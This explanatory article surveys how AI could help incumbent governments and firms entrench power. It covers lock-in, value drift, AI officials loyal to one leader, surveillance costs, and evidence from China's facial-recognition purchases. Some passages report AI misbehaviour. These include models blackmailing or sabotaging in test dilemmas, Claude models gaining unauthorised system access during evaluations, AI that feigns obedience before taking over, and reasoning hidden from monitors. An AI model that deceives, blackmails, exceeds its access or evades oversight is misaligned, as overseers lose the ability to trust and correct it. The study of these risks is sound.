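# AI-enabled entrenchment of incumbent governments and firms

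## Why those in power have needed other people, and how they have lost power

AI-enabled entrenchment is the use of artificial intelligence by a government or firm that already holds power to make that power harder to take away. The worry starts from the fact that leaders have long needed other people's cooperation. A president needs soldiers who will fight, officials who will carry out orders and people who will pay taxes. A chief executive needs staff. Any of these groups can refuse, and a leader who expects refusal has to bargain, persuade or hold back.

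Even dictators have needed other people, which is the starting point of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group might use AI to take over a state. Military force needs personnel, government needs civil servants and economic output needs a broad workforce, so all of these people keep some power under any constitution. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Anyone leading that many people has to convince them that the aim of their work is good, or at least acceptable. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

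People can stop a leader from taking or keeping power by refusing to cooperate. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win support throughout the army. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) uses this case to show why the military's choice matters even when civilians start the plot. But the need for cooperation is a weak check on rulers, because refusing is dangerous for anyone who does it alone. Stalin depended on millions of people and still ruled until he died. AI might do the work of soldiers, officials and employees, and a machine that reliably does what its owner wants would not refuse.

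### Entrenchment and lock-in

Entrenchment means making an incumbent harder to remove from power, for any length of time. The incumbent may be a government, an official, a firm or an executive. A president who gains five extra years in office by closing newspapers has entrenched himself, and so has a company that ties its customers into contracts they cannot afford to leave.

Lock-in is far bigger. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, was first released in October 2022 and is now online at Forethought. It says a feature of humanity's long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict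 the weather. Lock-in by this definition does not require a ruler, since it would include human extinction, or independent groups scattering into space in so many directions that nobody could ever coordinate them again.

The philosopher Toby Ord had used the word differently in *The Precipice* (2020), for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". His definition depends on whether anyone is able to make the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid it because it requires settling who counts as "anyone" and which options they have. Suppose a government hands its constitution to AI systems designed to oppose amendments. Change would clearly be unlikely, but it is hard to say whether it would be possible, because the systems could rewrite the text in a second but would never choose to.

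They admit that their own definition fails to distinguish a society that rashly makes somebody's current best guess permanent from a thoughtful one that remains free to change its mind but almost certainly won't. The difference matters for a question about power, because the citizens of the thoughtful society could still throw their government out.

Most entrenchment never comes near lock-in, but it could gradually grow into it. A dominant actor might secure its position for a few decades, use those decades to secure it for a few centuries, and continue in this way, with no single moment at which lock-in happened.

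Unlike entrenchment, a coup removes an incumbent. Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They left out 52 events in which the leader himself grabbed extra powers. These are usually called self-coups, and they are closer to entrenchment than to a coup proper. Forethought uses "coup" more loosely, so that a sitting head of state can stage one too.

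Backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on their own power, is one way incumbents become entrenched. It can only start in a democracy, so the term does not apply to a monarchy or a company.

In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in charge and pursue goals that no human intended. Entrenchment by an incumbent normally presupposes successful alignment, meaning that developers can make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend. Those goals can be anyone's, so even a perfectly aligned system may serve just one person. An incumbent could also wrongly believe that its AI is aligned. Forethought considers a case in which leaders seize power with AI that only pretends to obey them, then hold power until the AI takes over.

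### Four ways governments have lost power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name four sources of past instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. They do not claim that the list is complete or that its entries are separate. They use it only to argue that if the things that brought down past governments could disappear, the long record of fallen governments is weak evidence that every future one will fall. The list covers sovereign states, not firms. They also assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

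**Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, until Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting it. Japan's government had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably out of fear. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were so obviously richer and happier.

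AI's effect here is indirect. Forethought suggests that very fast AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all the others, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. In either case, there would be no outside country that could invade or that people could envy. The dictator of one middling country would still have such neighbours, with or without AI.

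**Ageing and succession.** Death removes rulers whom nobody has managed to remove, and Caplan considers this very important. On Econlib (2005), he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao died. He has also estimated an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if Stalin's life-extension programme had worked.

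That figure, and a reply to it, appear in a podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. The model estimates how much a factor such as age changes the chance of losing power at any given moment. When he modelled a world without ageing, the average dictator gained four years in power, on top of a typical 12 or so. A new dictator is at high risk of losing power quickly because he has so many enemies. The risk drops as he gets rid of them, stays fairly low, and slowly rises again later, partly because he is getting old. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the frightening people they have gathered around them.

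The two men are answering slightly different questions. Sandberg's four years, from what he called "a little statistical model", is an average over many short careers, so it is a poor guide to the rare ruler who survives everything except old age, as Stalin and Mao did. Ageing may also matter more now than it used to. The political scientist Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55.

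A dictator's regime usually survives his death. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of the cases the regime remained intact through the following year, compared with 43% after all other kinds of exit, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. That gap is easy to overinterpret, since plotters and invaders often mean to bring the regime down, and a ruler who stays in power until he dies has probably built a solid one. But 87% is high even without the comparison. Eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older when *When Dictators Die* (2016) appeared in the *Journal of Democracy*, and the essay gave little reason to expect that their deaths would lead to change.

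None of this refutes Caplan. The Soviet Communist Party outlasted Stalin by 38 years, and Mao's party still governs China. But both parties changed how they ruled after those leaders died, which a count of surviving regimes does not measure.

AI is supposed to remove the problem of succession because AI systems do not age and their owners can copy them, so a government that ran on them could keep carrying out a leader's wishes after his death. Faster medical research might also end ageing in humans. That would affect democracies too, where new generations of voters steadily bring new views as they replace older ones.

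**New technologies and new values.** Agriculture brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a technology may change values either by giving an advantage to groups with certain values, which then gain influence and imitators, or by changing how people communicate and so which ideas spread.

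They expect this to stop once a civilisation has invented every major technology. It could stop sooner if one coalition were already dominant and had as many aligned AI systems as it wanted, because no invention would then help a powerless faction enough to overturn the coalition. They allow, however, that a new technology might lead people to want a different government. A government that wanted to keep power, obey its population and leave the population's beliefs alone would then have to give up at least one of these aims.

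The argument applies only after somebody has become dominant. Until then, AI is itself the kind of new technology that can weaken incumbents. 80,000 Hours notes that the printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and that factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists.

**Internal rebellion** shows most directly how those in power depend on other people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish rebellions that a state's essential supporters launched, or allowed when they could have stopped them, from those that could succeed even if these supporters consistently opposed them.

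Coups by insiders have been common. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded, just under half. Africa and the Americas account for about two thirds of the attempts and Europe for 2.6%. Attempts have become much rarer since the mid-1960s, though the success rate rose late in the period, with 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeding. The count includes only attempts by people inside the state apparatus, so in all 227 successful coups, members of the leader's own state removed him. It excludes popular uprisings such as the 1960 student protests in South Korea, which led President Rhee to resign without anyone in the government trying to seize power.

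If AI systems aligned with the regime's goals took over its critical functions, the regime would have no essential human supporters who could turn on it. A wide enough gap in strength between the regime and its population would also make a popular uprising hopeless. Both claims depend on major conditions being met. Coups are also not always destabilising, since some stop a leader from making changes.

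### Three views of what AI would do

Writers who accept most of this history still disagree about what comes next. Some, chiefly Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, hold that advanced AI would make indefinite rule feasible. A person can accept this and still think it will probably never happen. A highly simplified calculation in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%.

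Another view is that power would concentrate but remain open to challenge. A firm or country might pull far ahead for a time before its rivals catch up. 80,000 Hours points out that someone who captured one government would still be far from making every important decision in the world, because no single institution has that power today.

The remaining view is that power will stay spread out. AI abilities might level off, or automating AI research might speed up progress only a little, so that no developer pulls far ahead of the others. Voters, the press and civil society also have much to lose, and they will resist if they can tell what is happening. 80,000 Hours presents this case but does not find it reassuring enough.

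These views differ on three questions. The first is whether any regime, however well equipped, could last indefinitely. The second is whether a government could do without the cooperation of its soldiers, officials and citizens. The less it needs them, the less their ability to refuse limits its power, even if no regime lasts forever. The third is whether a leading AI firm could keep its lead. People who expect power to stay distributed must assume that it could not.

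## Could AI make a regime last indefinitely?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that a regime could last indefinitely. They argue that an institution with AGI could store its goals without losing any detail, staff itself with AI systems that kept pursuing them, and defend itself against anyone who tried to stop it. They think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the major powers founded it together and gave it the means to protect itself. The institution might be a dictatorship, but the same methods would also work for one whose only job was to keep future decisions democratic.

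They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they say fairly little about whether anyone would want it. They even allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goals its builders could never change.

### Storing goals

Rulers can already leave written instructions, but a text covers only what its writers thought of. The Bible's writers, for example, did not record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought of a modern technology. With AGI, a regime could store a whole mind and ask it questions. The mind might be a digital emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time asking the founders how to handle awkward cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution,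 instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Digital storage also makes errors easy to correct. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of going bad in a given year, the chance that at least two of three copies go bad is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must go bad for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.001%.

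A regime that kept five copies of its stored data, checked them annually and replaced the bad ones would expect a failure about once in 100,000 years, or about ten times in a million years. With eleven copies, the chance of any failure in a million years would be about 0.04%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard storage as one of the solid parts of their argument because extra copies cost little and the risk falls exponentially as their number grows. The copies have to be stored far apart, since a meteor could destroy every copy in one building.

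### Preventing value drift

A regime must also act on its goals, and this part of the argument is weaker. An AI system that runs a ministry has to learn about the world, and learning might cause value drift, a gradual change in the goals that a person, AI system or institution pursues. Learning would not change goals that were stored separately, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's may be too. Error correction doesn't prevent this drift, because the computer has correctly processed the experience that changed the system's goals.

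Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the regime could start fresh copies of the original system, which have had no chance to drift, and brief them on the situation. A slanted briefing could mislead them, so different copies would receive the evidence in different orders and compare their conclusions. For routine work, the regime could frequently reset AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. An AI system doing research would have to run too long for constant resets, so copies that had spent much less time on the subject would supervise it and approve each new idea. The regime could also put its systems through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

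Some arguments might make copies of an AI system disagree, however carefully the regime briefed them. A regime that feared drift enough could forbid its systems to consider those arguments. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical, technological and social change so that its systems never faced a problem their founders had not already settled.

Majority voting is another of these precautions, but it works only against drift that is effectively random. If the five copies also face a 0.1% chance each year that a single experience changes all of them in the same way, the majority goes wrong about 0.1% of the time, a hundred times as often as before, and a thousand copies would do no better. For this reason, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman want the voters to have slightly different backgrounds. But the voters would all descend from one original and live in one world, and any flaw in the original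 would be in every copy from the start.

Experiments on current AI agents suggest that shared drift is a realistic worry. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that every agent tested tended to drift more from its instructions in long tasks that required it to adapt and put it under pressure to change course. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed a simulated stock portfolio with orders to maximise profit, while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, all the newer models followed their orders almost perfectly. But when they took over from an older, weaker model that had already drifted, and could see its history, several drifted too. Across all versions of the experiment, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

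These were simulations with ten runs each, and a similar experiment set in an emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The results also partly support the case for lock-in, because the same models behaved well when they started fresh, so resetting them would have worked. But supervisors have to look at what the supervised system has been doing, and could pick up its drift that way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise this danger and hope that a few unaffected testers would raise the alarm, or that tools could detect a change of goals without showing the supervisor what had caused it.

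Flaws can also pass from one generation of AI to the next. Developers often train a new model on answers that an older "teacher" model wrote. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemini got its confusion about dates and its willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test largely from its teacher. Removing some sets of training questions did not get rid of these traits, but having a different teacher answer the same questions did. A regime that used its existing AI to train the replacements might therefore keep a flaw it was trying to screen out, and all the replacements would share it.

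### Surviving disasters and enemies

The last step concerns threats from outside the AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power that acts to keep it. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and AI systems with nuclear power could keep running without it. Loyal AI systems would also far outnumber any human opponents and could watch them closely. Among human threats, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least certain about hacking, since a very centralised world might be open to attacks that a decentralised one would survive. Aliens could be stronger than the institution, but it probably would not meet any for billions of years.

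"Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" makes its most confident claim about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve that by stagnating completely. Lasting a trillion years would require enough technological progress to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable, and would allow far more time for surprises. Setting aliens aside, the paper judges it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long. It puts more weight on the cautious claim that there is at least a 20% chance that a trillion-year society is feasible. The paper reports no specific, credible objection to total stability, but it cannot show that it has covered every source of drift.

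### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He imagines the leaders of a world government who can make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether leaders could stay in power indefinitely depends on how their risk of losing it changes from one period to the next. If the risk is a constant 10% per period, their chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and it eventually tends to zero. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of survival levels off at about 81%. A falling risk is not always enough, however. If the risk is 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the chance of survival still tends to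 zero, though extremely slowly. For the leaders to have any chance of ruling forever, the risks of all the periods must add up to a finite total.

| Chance of losing power in each period | Survival after 10 periods (about 10,000 years) | Survival after 17 periods (about 1.3 million years) | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 17% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 74% | 70% | 0% |
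| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Longer periods do lower the annual risk. A 10% risk spread over 20 years is about half as large per year as the same risk spread over 10, so even the leaders in the top row have a 17% chance of lasting more than a million years. But for a regime to last indefinitely, the risk per period must also fall quickly, and MacAskill's example does not include any failure rates.

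He does give reasons to expect a regime's risk of losing power to fall. Besides the end of ageing and of disruptive inventions, he mentions that rulers could design successors who shared their values. He also expects very fast AI progress to create dangers, such as easily available bioweapons, that give leaders a reason to build surveillance systems they could later use to stay in power. The record of human dictators gives only mixed support for a falling risk, because in Anders Sandberg's model their risk of losing power eventually rises again, and not only because of age.

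MacAskill makes a stronger claim about likelihood than *AGI and Lock-in* does. He thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will permanently affect the course of civilisation. But much of what he has in mind is the survival of values, which he considers much more important than the survival of a particular person or regime. Values could be locked in without any government staying in office. He suggests, for example, that the American founders might turn out to have locked in some of their liberal values if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions around them.

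### Rivals abroad

A regime that controlled its own population perfectly could still lose a war. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that lock-in was possible, later called it one of the weaker points in his case that this is humanity's most important century. His *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* lists several sources of change that technology could greatly reduce, including death, generational turnover and a government's inability to see everything going on. Competition between societies could persist, however, because advanced governments could still attack each other or bargain under the threat of attack.

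Karnofsky thinks competition between countries might end. If AI made science move fast enough, a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of progress, and one country might dominate everyone else. The great powers might also divide up the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone, or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill makes a similar point about defence, but notes that past defensive advantages such as castles and trenches did not last. Karnofsky says he is "far from confident" about his reasoning.

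A regime that fears value drift would be safest if it stopped learning and stopped developing new technology. It could do that if it ruled the world, but a regime with rivals would fall behind them. To keep up, it would have to let its AI systems learn and improve, which would weaken its protection against drift. The paper's firmest claim, that a regime could stay stable for millions of years by stagnating, therefore does not apply to an ordinary country with powerful neighbours, however loyal its AI systems are.

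Continued competition could also narrow the range of likely futures. Karnofsky suggests that it might favour the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings until they filled most of the galaxy. That could count as lock-in because few other outcomes would remain likely, even though no individual regime would be safe.

### Do immortal things keep their values?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that AI systems could be immortal and so could hold their values forever. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also saw good reasons to doubt that an AI's values would be stored in a separate module that learning could not change.

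Immortality also doesn't help anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine immortal beings competing with each other. Hanson thought the only scenario in the book that could produce permanent rule was "foom", in which a single AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he considered it unlikely. He added that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

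This is a good answer to the claim that immortality alone would be enough. It is less effective against the scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, which is designed to catch AI systems that might drift. Those systems could be restarted regularly from their original state, whereas a nation cannot bring back its founding generation. Software usually rots because the machines and programs around it change while its own code stays the same, and a dominant regime could keep those surroundings fixed as well. Hanson's examples are a much stronger objection when a regime has to keep adapting, as any regime with rivals would.

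In his book, MacAskill had favoured institutions strong enough to restrain competition while humanity worked out what it valued. Hanson also warned that a central power of that kind could itself lock values in.

### How reliably can developers give AI a goal?

Everything above assumes that the regime's AI systems have the goals it intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman said that nobody had solved the problem of ensuring this when they wrote, and it remains unsolved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, judged most current systems to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

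A regime that trained AI soldiers on situations close to its loyalty tests might think they were loyal when they had only learned to pass the tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work to achieve a goal. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing such temptations reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations so close to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate audits.

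Other training methods generalized better. The researchers got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. So developers can, at least to some extent, teach an AI principles that it applies beyond the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues still could not rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

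More recent models have misbehaved outside fictional tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. The company had switched off some safeguards for these evaluations, and a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A regime would have reason to fear both faults in an AI official with real authority.

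*AGI and Lock-in* relies heavily on inspecting an AI's internal computations, which is supposed to catch what behavioural tests miss, but progress has been uneven. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team's newer tools, which translate internal activity into text, already help to monitor models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

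### Could a dominant regime afford to wait?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could probably align its AI with enough time and money, because it would face an easier problem than today's developers do. Today's developers are racing each other, so they need AI that is both safe and competitive. A dominant institution would only need it to be safe. It could ban more capable systems, use AI at roughly human level, and spend decades studying each design before trusting it. It could also tolerate small differences between the AI's values and its own.

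AI could do much of the work of correcting faults in the AI systems a regime relies on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train out ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests could already measure all ten faults. A regime planning for a million years would also have to worry about faults that nobody had thought to test for.

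The reply also depends on the regime already being dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define dominance partly as the ability to produce any number of reliably aligned AI systems, so a regime that still had to solve alignment would not yet be dominant. If it had gained its position by rushing unreliable AI into its army and police, it might be too late to be patient. They expect that if alignment failed, AI systems would probably end up in charge, which would remove the regime without returning power to other people.

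A regime could escape this problem if it became dominant before it depended on AI, for example because the major powers agreed to create a world government. The paper's claim about millions of years concerns this situation. But the paper treats agreement among powerful actors as a much bigger obstacle than cost. It speculates that AI might make agreement easier, because rivals could jointly build systems that enforced a compromise. MacAskill suggests much the same for treaties, if each side can verify what the other's AI systems will do. Such verification would need much better tools for reading an AI's goals than Lindsey describes.

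## Can a government use AI to do without its people's cooperation?

A ruler who wanted to govern without his people's cooperation would need AI that stayed loyal for only a few decades. It could replace the officials and soldiers who carry out his orders, provide inspection and surveillance that no state could otherwise afford, and replace the revenue that now comes from taxing workers.

### Officials and soldiers who never refuse

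In their 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn about singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce puts obedience to one leader or small group above the law and the duties of office. Human officials can obstruct an order they think is wrong, for example by interpreting it narrowly, telling a journalist or refusing to carry it out. An AI system trained to obey the president would do none of this, which would matter most in bodies that exist to restrain him, such as an electoral commission. He could later use AI to replace even his own allies, the group that Anders Sandberg said brings down most dictators.

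Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar do not expect AI systems to be this obedient by default. They expect strong pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, but they think a determined leader could overcome it. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking that military robots obey him would sound reasonable. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the commander without deciding which comes first, and an army facing a war might deploy them before anyone had decided. AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the person they appear to serve.

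To do without its people's cooperation, a government would need AI that can do the physical work of soldiers as well as the desk work of officials. This was far beyond the systems of 2025, and armies still need soldiers at the end of 2026. A partly automated army would leave power with the people it still needed, such as the technicians who repaired its robots.

People can stop acting as a check before a machine replaces them, if they approve its recommendations too quickly to find reasons to object. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza. The military said that analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria. According to investigative reports, however, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each one, confirming that the person was male, even though the system had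 an error rate of about 10%.

### Laws that nobody had the staff to enforce

Governments often have more legal power than they use, because investigating people takes staff. Automated enforcement, the use of AI to detect breaches of rules and act on them with little or no human labour, would let them use that power in full or selectively. A ruler who punished every minor offence would soon anger his own supporters. He would do better to have AI search only his opponents' tax returns and business records, and each resulting prosecution might still be lawful.

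A government can turn an ordinary service into a means of policing protest, as Moscow did with its metro. The city introduced Sfera, which lets passengers pay by facial recognition, as a convenience. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters said that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

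Watching everybody all the time would be much more expensive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman noted in *AGI and Lock-in*, also from Forethought, that about $10 an hour in 2022 would rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably did at least as much computing as a human brain. At that price, running one AI watcher around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. Running one for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced in 2022.

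The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that trend has held since 2022, the same computing now costs between $1 and $5 an hour. At those rates, the price would fall to a hundredth of its 2022 level between about 2030 and 2048.

| Price per hour | One person watched for a year | 8 billion people watched for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (2022) | $87,600 | $700 trillion |
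| $5 | $43,800 | $350 trillion |
| $1 | $8,760 | $70 trillion |
| $0.10 (a hundredfold fall) | $876 | $7 trillion |

These figures cover only computing, not cameras or microphones, and they assume software that can understand what it sees as well as a human guard could. In 2022, the world had only enough chips to run a few million such systems.

A government could manage with far less surveillance, though. Checking on each person for about 15 minutes a day would cut the cost a hundredfold, even if prices did not fall. Since coups come from insiders, a ruler who fears one might mainly watch his officers and senior officials. Constant surveillance of 100,000 people would have cost about $9 billion a year even in 2022, which a large state could afford. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime that already dominated the world might need to watch only for people building weapons of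 mass destruction, building a rival power, or trying to escape into space.

### Income that does not come from workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed productive workers and motivated soldiers. It says this need helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within about two generations.

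A government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its people's cooperation, so it has less reason to care whether they prosper. People who pay no tax also tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. These effects are part of what economists call the "resource curse". If AI did most of the work in an economy, most tax revenue might come from the profits of AI firms, and governments could become unaccountable in much the same way.

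The comparison with oil states is imperfect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of income need not ruin a country whose institutions are already strong. Unlike oil wells, AI firms can move abroad, and a ruler who stopped depending on taxpayers might come to depend on a few executives. But the comparison understates the danger in one way, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police and army, and AI might replace them as well.

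A government could stop depending on its people's cooperation without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because rival countries do, because it costs less than human staff, and because AI officials would not take bribes or build up their own power bases. Citizens might go on voting while the real decisions moved to AI systems that neither they nor their politicians understood. But the politicians would then be losing power too, so the paper makes a stronger case that citizens could lose their influence than that today's rulers would keep theirs.

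### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence that AI already helps a government control its people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts and found 28,023 that police and other public-security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms.

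Local governments responded to unrest by buying more AI. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect unrest. The places with the most facial recognition might therefore have the most protests even if it was preventing some. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain and wind, which the police cannot control, affect whether people in a particular town join in. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours protest should lead to fewer protests in towns that already have a lot of the technology than in towns that have little.

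A one-standard-deviation increase in past AI purchases reduced the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half, although cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run places bought more technology and had fewer protests. Still, the police chose where to buy AI, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment, and the main result is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis.

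The technology also replaced some people. Police forces that bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks, analysing the AI's output. Repression also helped to pay for better AI. Firms that won their first security contract in a district with recent unrest produced about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses.

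Fewer local protests do not necessarily make a regime safer. People who stay at home may be just as angry, and facial recognition in the streets does little to stop a plot among generals. The Communist Party also stayed in power throughout the study period, so the study includes no case of a government falling. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

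More recent work suggests that China still needs a lot of human labour to keep order. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, reports that AI scans online posts first and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. He says it is unclear whether AI has made public security much cheaper overall. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. Law also points out that the authorities were slow to deal with people who held up blank sheets of paper to protest against strict Covid rules.

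Democracies use similar tools. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that democracies and autocracies shared many of the features that enable repression, though they had expected large differences. These features included linked databases, gaps in the law and safeguards that users ignored. For example, the American company Flock Safety has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police must give a reason when they search its data, but they often enter one too vague for anyone to check.

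This does not mean elections and courts make no difference. Sania and colleagues deliberately chose systems used for surveillance or policing, and left the features that might prevent abuse for later research. Only one of the six systems was formally shut down. Amsterdam officials ended SlimmeCheck, which the city had built to detect welfare fraud, after audits found bias.

### What frightened people do not tell a ruler

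A ruler whom everyone fears may not know what people think of him. Economists call this the dictator's dilemma, and *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) traces the term to Ronald Wintrobe. Repression can make the problem worse over time. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a dictator who represses people has more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty instead of competence. He then makes more mistakes because nobody who knows better can stop him.

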